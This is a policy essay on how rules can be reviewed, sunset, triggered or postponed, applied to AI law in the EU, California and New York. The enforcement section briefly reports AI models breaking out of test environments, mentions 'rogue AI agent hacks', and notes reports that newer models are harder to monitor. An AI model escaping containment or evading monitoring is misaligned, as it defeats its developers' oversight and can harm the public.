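A review clause obliges someone to reconsider a rule by a set date, but not to change it. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency is often late, and it finished its 1997 revision of the limits on airborne particles only after the American Lung Association persuaded a court to set a deadline. Still, it tightened or replaced those limits in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2024, far more often than OSHA has revised most of its 1971 limits. Congress also paid for a large research programme on particles after 1997, which gave the EPA better evidence for later reviews.

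Few agencies combine planned reviews with planned research. In a 2010 survey, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for US health, safety and environmental programmes that had committed to revising their rules and also worked to produce the knowledge needed to do so. They examined 32 programmes that seemed likely to qualify, and only five did. The share among all programmes is presumably lower, since these were promising candidates.

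In 2007, GAO examined reviews by nine federal agencies and found that those required by law or executive order most often left the rule unchanged. Agencies made changes more often after reviews they had chosen to do. This doesn't prove that compulsory reviews are useless, since agencies naturally choose to review rules they already suspect are wrong.

In 2011, President Obama ordered agencies to plan regular reviews of their important rules. They responded with 26 plans containing more than 580 initiatives. But as Wansley points out, neither this order nor a second one in 2012 required an agency to act on what its reviews found. The 2012 order also gave priority to changes that would save money or reduce paperwork, so a rule that had become too weak was less likely to get attention.

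### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The deadline is meant to force legislators to reconsider the rule seriously, but they can do so only if they have time and somebody has collected the evidence.

Legislators sometimes keep almost every expiring rule. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A rule can also lapse when hardly anyone wants it to. In July 2023, the House of Representatives voted 409–1 to extend security rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals, but the Senate did not vote in time and the rules expired.

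US states have tried sunset reviews on a larger scale. From 1976, about three dozen states passed laws that would close agencies or licensing boards unless legislators renewed them. By 1990, about a dozen had repealed or suspended these laws, according to the political scientist Richard Kearney. In 2015, Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation, although reviewers had recommended many more. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again 30 years later.

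These studies suggest that an expiry date seldom defeats an organised group that wants to keep a rule. It helps an organised group that wants the rule gone, because blocking a renewal is easier than winning a repeal. AI companies would often want a safety rule gone. A review clause is therefore safer where a lapse could be catastrophic, and a sunset clause makes more sense where the main worry is a useless rule that nobody will remove.

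Gersen and Posner (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that a law's timing can matter as much as its content, because it determines when the burdens and benefits arrive and so who gets them. Legislators may be tempted to time a decision for their own advantage. Gersen and Posner think rules restricting when legislatures and agencies may act can reduce such conflicts of interest and improve deliberation. One such rule would fix a review date years ahead, before anyone knows which party or company it will favour.

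### Triggers

A trigger brings a rule into force, or tightens it, when something measurable happens, as with the FAA's limits on engine shutdowns. The rule has to specify what is measured, who measures it, the threshold and the consequence. Winter and Bullock recommend such "if-then" rules for AI.

A trigger can go off as intended and still fail if politicians can ignore what it requires. Under a 2003 law, the US president must propose savings if Medicare's trustees project in two successive annual reports that general tax revenue will soon cover more than 45% of the programme's costs. President Bush sent a proposal in 2008, but the House suspended the special procedure for considering it. President Obama sent none, despite further warnings.

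Other triggers are too vague. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers. According to Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026), developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, and review would become mandatory once the process had been shown to work. Unless someone defines what would show this, developers could dispute for years whether the process works.

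Under Wansley's scheme, the agency would announce the next limit in advance, and outsiders could trigger a second analysis. These outsiders could include campaign groups as well as companies with new technology. The agency would start from its original estimates and consider only new information. The analysis could even lead to a looser limit if the new figures supported it.

Wansley's main example is lead. In 1950 doctors saw no reason to treat children whose blood lead was up to three times the level that would later prompt aggressive treatment. The federal government first seriously restricted lead paint in 1971, and a complete ban on leaded petrol took effect only in 1995. Wansley argues that a modest early limit, with a stricter one already announced, might have brought safer paint and fuel to market sooner. That is plausible, but nobody can check it. Companies would also invest in response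 to such an announcement only if they expected the next government to honour it.

### Default assumptions

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, set out how regulators should handle default assumptions in two reports. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) pointed out that every estimate of a chemical's danger has gaps that data cannot fill, such as how to predict the effects of low doses in people from those of high doses in rats. It recommended that agencies decide in advance which assumption to use for each gap. Analysts would then treat similar chemicals alike and find it harder to pick assumptions that suited a policy they already favoured.

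*Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) supported the EPA's use of defaults but asked the agency to explain the scientific and policy reasons for each one and to say what evidence would justify departing from it. The committee could not agree on how strong that evidence should be.

In 1991 the EPA agreed to disregard certain kidney tumours in male rats if researchers showed that the tumours arose through a protein that male rats produce in large amounts and people do not. It listed the laboratory findings that would establish this. The Delaney clause did not allow the FDA to make a similar exception for Red No. 3.

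A default fails when officials keep it after the evidence no longer supports it. In 1998 the EPA concluded that chloroform probably causes cancer only above a certain dose, and proposed a goal of 300 parts per billion for drinking water. After objections, it returned to its default assumption that no dose is safe and set the goal at zero. A federal appeals court rejected the zero goal in 2000 because the law required the EPA to use the best available science.

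A default also determines who has a reason to do research. AI developers would have more reason to produce evidence if regulators assumed that a model was dangerous until its developer showed otherwise.

### Delegated updating

Legislators can fix a duty in a statute and let an agency change the numbers. California's SB 1047 would have let an agency change its computation threshold, but changing its minimum training cost of $100 million would have taken a new bill. Winter and Bullock note that within months DeepSeek had built one of the world's best models on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They also think legislators probably added the cost minimum to reassure small companies, and a number that is hard to change can benefit the people it protects.

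Delegation fails if the agency doesn't use its power. The Commerce Department had almost 15 months to replace the interim threshold in President Biden's order, but got no further than proposing a reporting rule. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency also needs explicit authority to update a definition. Officials are also less accountable to voters than legislators are, so Winter and Bullock would limit what the agency may decide and have elected politicians oversee it.

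### Principles first, rules later

Lawmakers may not yet know enough to set even a provisional number. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad duties, such as keeping the risks from the most advanced models at an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers met these duties, and the rules would probably become more specific as good practice emerged.

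They would decide separately how specific each duty should be. A specific rule makes sense if people understand the risk, know what reduces it and need legal certainty. It should come from whoever has the expertise and can update it easily, as long as their interests are close enough to the public's. By these tests, the government could already specify which information developers must report. It should not yet dictate which dangerous abilities require which safeguards, because experts disagree too much.

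As Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, the approach assumes that developers know the most about safety but have interests that differ from the public's. Regulators must therefore be able to recognise a bad safety plan even though they could not write a good one. This is often possible, since finding a gap in an argument is easier than constructing the argument. But an agency with few experts may miss the gaps, and a broad duty then leaves companies to judge their own compliance.

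Rules do not always become more specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards broader ones from the 1990s, after accidents such as Three Mile Island had shown that detailed rules did not guarantee safety. Those regulators also started out knowing more than the industry because the technology came from the military, whereas AI regulators know less than the industry.

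### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock extend this way of thinking from single rules to the whole of AI policy. Under "radical optionality", their April 2026 proposal, governments would avoid restrictive rules for now and prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They start from four assumptions:

- Someone may well develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
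- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, how they will help or harm people, or how best to govern them.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

To prepare, developers would report sensitive information to the government and publish the rest, and auditors would later check whether the developers' safety plans were adequate and whether the developers followed them. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of dismissal, even if nobody had broken a law. Governments would test models, help companies protect the models' weights from foreign spies, and hire more experts than they need today. Congress would not override state AI laws on a subject until it had decided on a federal approach.

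Winter and Bullock would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that, given the stakes, even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth taking. The same reasoning could justify restrictive rules, which might also have a small chance of preventing a disaster. They answer that restrictions slow innovation that could itself prevent a pandemic or a war, and that research would continue in authoritarian countries anyway. Their case therefore depends more on preparation doing little harm than on the size of the stakes.

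Winter and Bullock are probably right that reporting is cheap. They estimate that the rule the Commerce Department proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Audits would cost more. The biggest constraint may be finding skilled staff, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI, its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

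If governments write rules before building this capacity, officials may lack the expertise to enforce them. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses this risk in relation to Europe's precautionary approach.

### Would a prepared government act in time?

A government can have experts, evidence and legal powers and still act too late, as OSHA did with silica.

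Winter and Bullock do not list this among the four objections they answer, but parts of their essay respond to it. They concede that preparation may eventually not be enough, and argue that an agency that starts hiring only when the danger is unmistakable will probably miss the chance for a measured response. They tell those who want strict rules now that an international ban on developing the most advanced AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Bullock (2026) accepts that radical optionality does not go far enough by their standards, but says it would still improve on the status quo.

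The events of 2026 support the case for preparing early. In Hyperdimensional, Ball recalled fearing that once AI's dangers became visible, policymakers would panic and respond more harshly than necessary. The White House did improvise restrictions. Leicht observes that officials often partly reverse such measures, but some part usually remains. A government with more experts and clearer powers might have chosen better restrictions.

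Preparation alone does not settle when to act. Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate if it becomes clear that they must, but do not define what would make it clear. They also note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, which is a reason to doubt that it could legislate quickly in a crisis. An agency that already had the power to restrict a model could move faster, but Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because governments might abuse them. Their if-then rules are the best answer to these problems, because legislators who agree on the trigger and its consequence beforehand do not have to reach agreement during the emergency. The consequence must apply directly to companies or the agency, or it may have as little effect as the Medicare warnings did.

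### Does it suit the industry?

AI companies would also like to avoid restrictive rules, so they might welcome radical optionality. OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested expanding CAISI's role, and none of the companies that would have fallen under the Biden-era reporting rule objected to its basic idea.

Winter and Bullock acknowledge this overlap, but they reject leaving safety to the companies. They write that companies put their shareholders first, and that a voluntary agreement cannot stop a company from abandoning it when billions of dollars are at stake. Bullock argues that a capable regulator would benefit companies too, because if the public one day demands action, companies may prefer a government that can respond competently and narrowly.

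Company support does not make a policy wrong. In the earlier worked example, a company gained most from delay when the truth was unlikely to emerge. Compulsory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection make the truth more likely to emerge, so companies gain less from delay. But the restraint helps companies whether or not the government ever builds the capacity, and legislators could easily adopt only the restraint because it costs nothing. By late 2026 the US Congress had done roughly that, leaving the most advanced models without a federal safety law and CAISI with little money.

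### A specimen clause

Legislators could avoid that outcome by putting the duty to produce evidence and the conditions for restricting a model in the same provision. With illustrative numbers, it might read:

> 1. Before releasing a covered model, the developer must run the Agency's current cyberattack test and report the results to the Agency.
> 2. The Agency must presume that a covered model can carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer may rebut this presumption with a passing result or other evidence of comparable quality. Until it does, the developer must offer the model only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.
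> 3. If the Agency confirms within any 12 months that two models with passing results can carry out serious cyberattacks, a passing result does not rebut the presumption until the Agency publishes a revised test.
> 4. By 1 March 2029, and every two years afterwards, the Agency must compare the reported results with the models' behaviour in use. It must then decide, with published reasons, whether to change the test or end the presumption. Any person may ask a court to enforce this deadline.

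The first paragraph creates a duty to produce evidence. It refers to the Agency's current test, so the Agency can improve the test without a new law. The statute should also authorise the Agency to define "covered model" and "serious cyberattack".

The second paragraph contains a cautious default assumption. Developers have a commercial reason to produce evidence against it, as airlines did when they wanted longer routes. A developer with a harmless model loses some early sales, but the restriction ends once it provides the evidence. Allowing evidence other than the test result matters because the test may be wrong.

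The trigger in the third paragraph requires two failures because a single one may be bad luck. Suppose that 20 models pass in a year and the failures are independent. If the test is good and each passing model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, two or more failures will occur in about 2% of years. If the test is poor and the chance is 10%, they will occur in about 61% of years. If the trigger were one failure, the good test would be suspended in about 18% of years. The Agency does not have to wait for real attacks, because independent testers can also show that a model is dangerous. For a hazard that could kill thousands of people, one confirmed failure in testing should be enough.

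Even if every failure came to light, this trigger would miss the poor test in about 39% of years. It would also never reveal a test that is too strict, since harmless models that fail it do not cause attacks. The review in the fourth paragraph can catch both mistakes if the Agency has enough staff and can see how people use the models. If the Agency misses the deadline, the rule stays in force and anyone can go to court, as the American Lung Association did.

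## The European Union: duties enacted before the standards existed

The European Union enacted binding duties for AI before anyone had written the technical standards for meeting them. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, states many duties in general terms, as Schuett and colleagues recommend when good practice is still emerging. Standards bodies were due to supply the details before the duties for "high-risk" systems took effect, but they were late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed those duties by 12 to 16 months.

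### General duties, detailed standards

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most AI systems almost unregulated. Its longest list of duties applies to high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who can get a loan. The Act treats these stand-alone systems separately from AI built into products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

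The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs and ensure people can oversee it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying how often a CV sorter, for example, may be wrong. It also allows some risk to remain if that risk "is judged to be acceptable". Kaplow would call these requirements standards in the American sense, because most of their content is decided later.

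Much of that content should come from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that write European technical standards. The Commission asked them to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. When they finish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity" with the duties it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who would have to show that the company's system breaks the law. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that its system meets those duties.

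As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that neglect fundamental rights or differ from what it asked for. But it can do this only if no harmonised standard covers the duty and it expects none within a reasonable period. Standards bodies that are late but seem close to finishing can therefore prevent the Commission from using the fallback. The Commission must also repeal its specifications once a harmonised standard covers the same duties, so it has little reason to start writing them when a standard may be only months away.

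### Late standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them to deliver the standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing since updated, records that they missed this deadline and a second one in August 2025. A Council of the EU document gives the second deadline as August 2026. By then they had published only one of the standards, so they missed that date too.

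Part of the delay probably came from starting early. The Commission made its request more than a year before the EU published the final Act, so the committee was drafting standards for a law that legislators were still changing. The committee also could not do what OSHA did in 1971 and copy an existing standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for setting up an AI management system, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's.

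National members of CEN and CENELEC normally comment on a draft standard and later hold a formal vote on the final text. In October 2025, to save time, the two bodies decided to skip the vote and publish a draft directly if it does well in the first consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the committee will deal with any comments in the next version, which it will start preparing immediately after publication. This resembles a provisional rule, but the announcement gives no date for the next version, and companies that have already complied with the first may resist changes.

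The standard they had published by then was EN 18286, on quality management, which appeared in July 2026 and was given legal effect by the Commission in October. Its legal effect is much narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests with the line "This standard changes everything." Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a company following the standard gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only, which concerns how a provider organises and documents its work. That article does not settle how accurate a system should be or what counts as adequate human oversight, and the standards on those subjects were still in development in October 2026.

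### Measuring error and accepting it

The committee has to settle some factual questions. Suppose a CV sorter wrongly rejects 4% of qualified men and 6% of qualified women. A standard can specify how to measure these rates and how many CVs the provider must test. With 1,000 qualified candidates of each sex, a gap of two percentage points is just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level. Engineers can also test whether an investigator could reconstruct a bad decision from a system's logs, and measure how often a known attack succeeds.

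The Act leaves open whether a two-point gap is acceptable. The provider might close it by rejecting more qualified men, or by paying people to read more CVs, and no measurement shows which is better or whether either is worth doing. The committee may have to decide, or it may tell each provider to choose a limit and write down the reasons.

The committee's membership therefore matters, because a decision about what discrimination is acceptable may depend on who takes part, whereas outsiders can check a measurement method by repeating the measurement. Someone who had been researching the AI standards complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports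 that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the process more transparent. The committee had been working for more than five years by then.

Legislators foresaw part of the problem, since one reason the Commission can adopt common specifications is that standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. But that only moves the decision from a private committee to the Commission, and the Act gives neither of them a figure to apply.

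### The postponement

The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied. It moved those duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

According to the regulation, standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and national governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. Its reasoning is that keeping the original date could have raised companies' costs significantly, and that the date did not justify the increase. The lateness of the standards and the extra cost to companies of complying without them are both matters of fact, but the regulation gives no estimate of that cost or of the harm that people might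 suffer during the delay. Whether the saving justifies the harm is a judgement about acceptable risk.

The EU had already decided that biased hiring software and faulty medical AI were hazards. It was waiting for a committee to finish writing the standards, whereas the regulator in the earlier worked example was waiting to learn whether a hazard was real. More research would not necessarily have made the committee finish sooner.

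Critics attacked the delay for opposing reasons. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a campaign group, told Euronews (2025) that people could be refused a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels had only given itself more time. Raposo is right that a delay does not fix a badly designed duty. Companies will still face most of the duties in 2027, even if they are excessive, and people will have gone 16 months without any protection the duties would have provided.

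Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, blamed lobbying for the changes. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports their calculation that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. This suggests that companies had more chance to shape the changes, but it does not show that the official reason was a pretext, because the standards were missing.

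A stronger criticism is that the EU postponed too much at once. The delayed duties include keeping logs, which would have produced evidence about how these systems fail. Casper and colleagues would not delay process rules of this kind. The EU could have kept the August 2026 deadline for logs and postponed the requirements on accuracy and robustness. Companies would have complained that they had no standard for logs either, but keeping clumsy logs is a much smaller mistake than setting a bad limit on errors.

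The new regulation shows that legislators can act without a standard when they agree about the harm. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator that could foreseeably produce such material, unless its provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. No harmonised standard defines that phrase. The preamble says only that safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. Providers must work out the details themselves, as they would have had to for high-risk systems.

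### A fixed date or a trigger

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the high-risk duties some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped that condition and kept the final dates.

A trigger tied to the standards could have brought the duties into force sooner if the standards had arrived quickly. But it would also have given companies with experts on the committee a reason to work slowly, and nobody could have planned around a date that depended on the Commission's decision. A fixed date avoids both problems, but if the standards are still incomplete in late 2027, the EU will again have to choose between enforcing the duties without them and postponing the duties a second time.

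Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Some probably will count on one, because companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they had to, while those that ignored the deadline lost nothing. Companies that doubt the new deadline will hold may take fewer precautions, much as they do in Fagan and Khan's model when a law is far off.

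The final negotiations were mostly about whether to regulate AI in machinery, medical devices, toys and similar products through the existing safety law for each product, as a group of governments led by Germany wanted. The talks broke down over this in April 2026. The agreement of May 7 made the change only for machinery, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). Much of the dispute was over a factual question, whether existing product laws already deal with the dangers that AI adds. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave Soares the example of a chatbot in a doll that tells a child to do something harmful. In Caroli's view, nobody could hold the manufacturer to account until toy safety law had its own rules on AI. The regulation lets the Commission switch off particular AI Act duties where a product law gives equivalent protection, so officials can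 settle the question one product at a time.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111 of the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption was in the original law, but the postponement makes it much larger. The cut-off was August 2, 2026 for every high-risk system. It is now the day the duties start for each type of system, which gives providers of stand-alone systems another 16 months to release exempt products, and manufacturers of products such as medical devices another two years.

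If a provider sells even one unit before the cut-off, every later unit of the same type and model is also exempt as long as the design stays the same, according to the regulation's preamble. For example, a company that plans to launch a CV sorter in January 2028 could instead sell a first copy in November 2027 and keep selling that version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the riskiest systems gain most from an early launch, because they would otherwise have the most obligations.

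The exemption may also discourage repairs. If the company later finds that its CV sorter is biased and needs a significant redesign, making the fix would trigger the full set of duties, which the company could avoid by leaving the design alone. It would still have to obey the Act's bans and other laws, including those on discrimination, but enforcing them would depend on someone else discovering the bias.

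How much the exemption matters depends on how quickly providers redesign their systems. If they significantly change a fifth of the remaining exempt systems each year, about half will still be exempt after three years and a third after five. If they change half each year, only 3% will be exempt after five. AI companies update their products often, so the exemption may shrink quickly. But the authorities have yet to show how large a change must be to count as significant, and companies now have a reason to keep their changes small enough to keep the exemption.

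There is a case for some exemption, because without one providers would have to assess every old system at once, including many they designed before any standard existed. But this justifies extra time, not a permanent exemption, and the Act sets an end date elsewhere.

| Already on the market when the duties begin | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| High-risk system for private customers | Only after a significant design change |
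| High-risk system intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 |
| General-purpose model released before August 2, 2025 | By August 2, 2027 |
| Generator of synthetic images, sound, video or text, for the duty to mark its output | By December 2, 2026 |

A bank's credit-scoring software can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, while similar software used by a welfare office must comply by 2030. The difference is hard to justify by risk, since an unfair refusal can do serious damage in either case.

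### General-purpose models and their code

The EU did not postpone its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models, generally those above the 10²⁵ threshold, must also address "systemic" risks, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI.

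No harmonised standard exists for these duties either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. Instead it points developers to a voluntary code of practice that independent experts finished in July 2025. The code describes how developers can meet the law, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A developer can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but it does not create a presumption of conformity that the authorities would have to rebut. The 2026 regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act. Like ACGIH's exposure limits, the code should be easier to revise because it has little legal force, but it protects the public less if a developer leaves it.

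Much of the code concerns how a company manages risk. Its eighth commitment, for example, requires developers to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is effective. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission did not publish its report on how to interpret this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), until October 2026, more than a year after the duties began.

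How much risk is acceptable is a harder question, and the code has developers set and apply their own criteria for it. The duty therefore applies before officials have made that value judgement. Officials can compare the companies' criteria and object to the weakest, but until they do, each developer decides how much danger the public should bear.

It is reasonable to treat developers of the most capable models differently from companies that make high-risk systems, as Kaplow's argument about detailed rules suggests. The developers can also afford lawyers and meet regularly with officials, whereas many of the other companies are small and need written instructions.

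### The first months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed the break-ins by their models, so the Commission immediately had incidents to investigate. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

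Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that by September 1 the Commission had asked more than 30 companies for information about model safety and copyright. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

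That is some evidence in favor of binding disclosure duties. The companies shared some information voluntarily, but they chose what to share. The AI Office could use its legal powers to request the rest.

The incidents also exposed a weakness in how the Act defines its scope. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market, not to those still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. No court has ruled on this. The official's reading would let the Commission act after a break-in, but it seems to leave no duty to prevent one during testing. The Act's drafters had mostly pictured AI as a product that becomes dangerous when sold. This apparent gap supports Ball's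 view that regulators should watch the company as well as its models.

In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By late November it had announced no fine. Four months is too short to judge whether the duties have made any model safer.

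In an open letter to EU leaders, three campaign groups asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked that the EU be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that ability, the AI Office can tell when a company's answers are incomplete but will struggle to verify complete ones.

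## The United States, Britain and China: disclosure now, safety limits later

California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Because their laws do not set a level of safety that models must reach, the two states have avoided the EU's trouble with missing standards. The US Congress and the British Parliament have not yet enacted even these requirements for the most advanced models, and China's binding rules mostly concern what AI services show to the public.

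### California's veto and second attempt

California first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to file their safety plans with California's attorney general. If a model under a developer's control did harm or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could have held that developer liable. Developers would also have needed a way to switch such a model off.

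Besides doubting that only the largest models were dangerous, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and would have applied strict requirements to even the most basic uses of a large model. He also rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, presumably meaning research into how their abilities were developing. But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

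Newsom then convened a group of experts to collect more evidence and propose a policy. The legislature cited the group's principles when it passed SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The extra year did not resolve Newsom's doubts about scope. SB 53 covers only models above the same compute threshold as SB 1047, and most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The main change was that SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a poorly chosen threshold does less harm. If SB 1047 had missed a dangerous model, its developer would have escaped a safety duty, whereas under SB 53 the public only loses information about it.

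Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. A draft described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee required yearly outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the small audit industry time to grow. The final law does not require them. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept the public from seeing risk assessments of models that companies use internally.

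### A developer's own rules

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights. It must also cover models the company uses only internally, which the EU's rules may miss. When the company releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months or so, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

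The statute lets each developer choose its own thresholds and does not specify a test or a result that would make a model too dangerous to release. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. A company can also withdraw an inconvenient promise by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of any covered company's yearly revenue, so bad publicity may worry these companies more.

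The Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Nobody has to review whether the frameworks reduce risk, or at what point a risk becomes unacceptable.

### New York drops its safety duty

New York's legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that required more than disclosure. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) describes the act as of June 2025, when it required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to implement "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. Violators could face penalties of $10 million to $30 million.

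Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to change it. She objected in her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 removed the duty to take appropriate safeguards and copied most of SB 53.

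| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can add reporting duties | The legislature | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
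| First official report on incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |

Hochul was right that "appropriate" gave developers little guidance. Salib had answered that every law contains vague terms, and that vague duties have advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions. New York could have addressed both points by keeping the duty and letting an agency add detail as practice improved, which is roughly what Schuett and colleagues recommend.

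New York did give its new office some power to adapt. The office can require more reporting and publication, including follow-up information after an incident (New York State Senate, 2026). It can also recommend changes to any part of the act in its yearly report, not only to the definitions. Large developers pay the office's costs, which partly addresses Dickinson and Frazier's warning about governments that collect disclosures without the staff to read them. But the office can't set a safety limit, so that decision is left to the legislature.

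Other states are also concentrating on disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that bills after SB 1047 put more weight on transparency and less on liability, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus around publishing and implementing safety frameworks. Illinois has gone a little further and will require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's overview for companies, *United States*.

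### Have the disclosure laws produced useful evidence?

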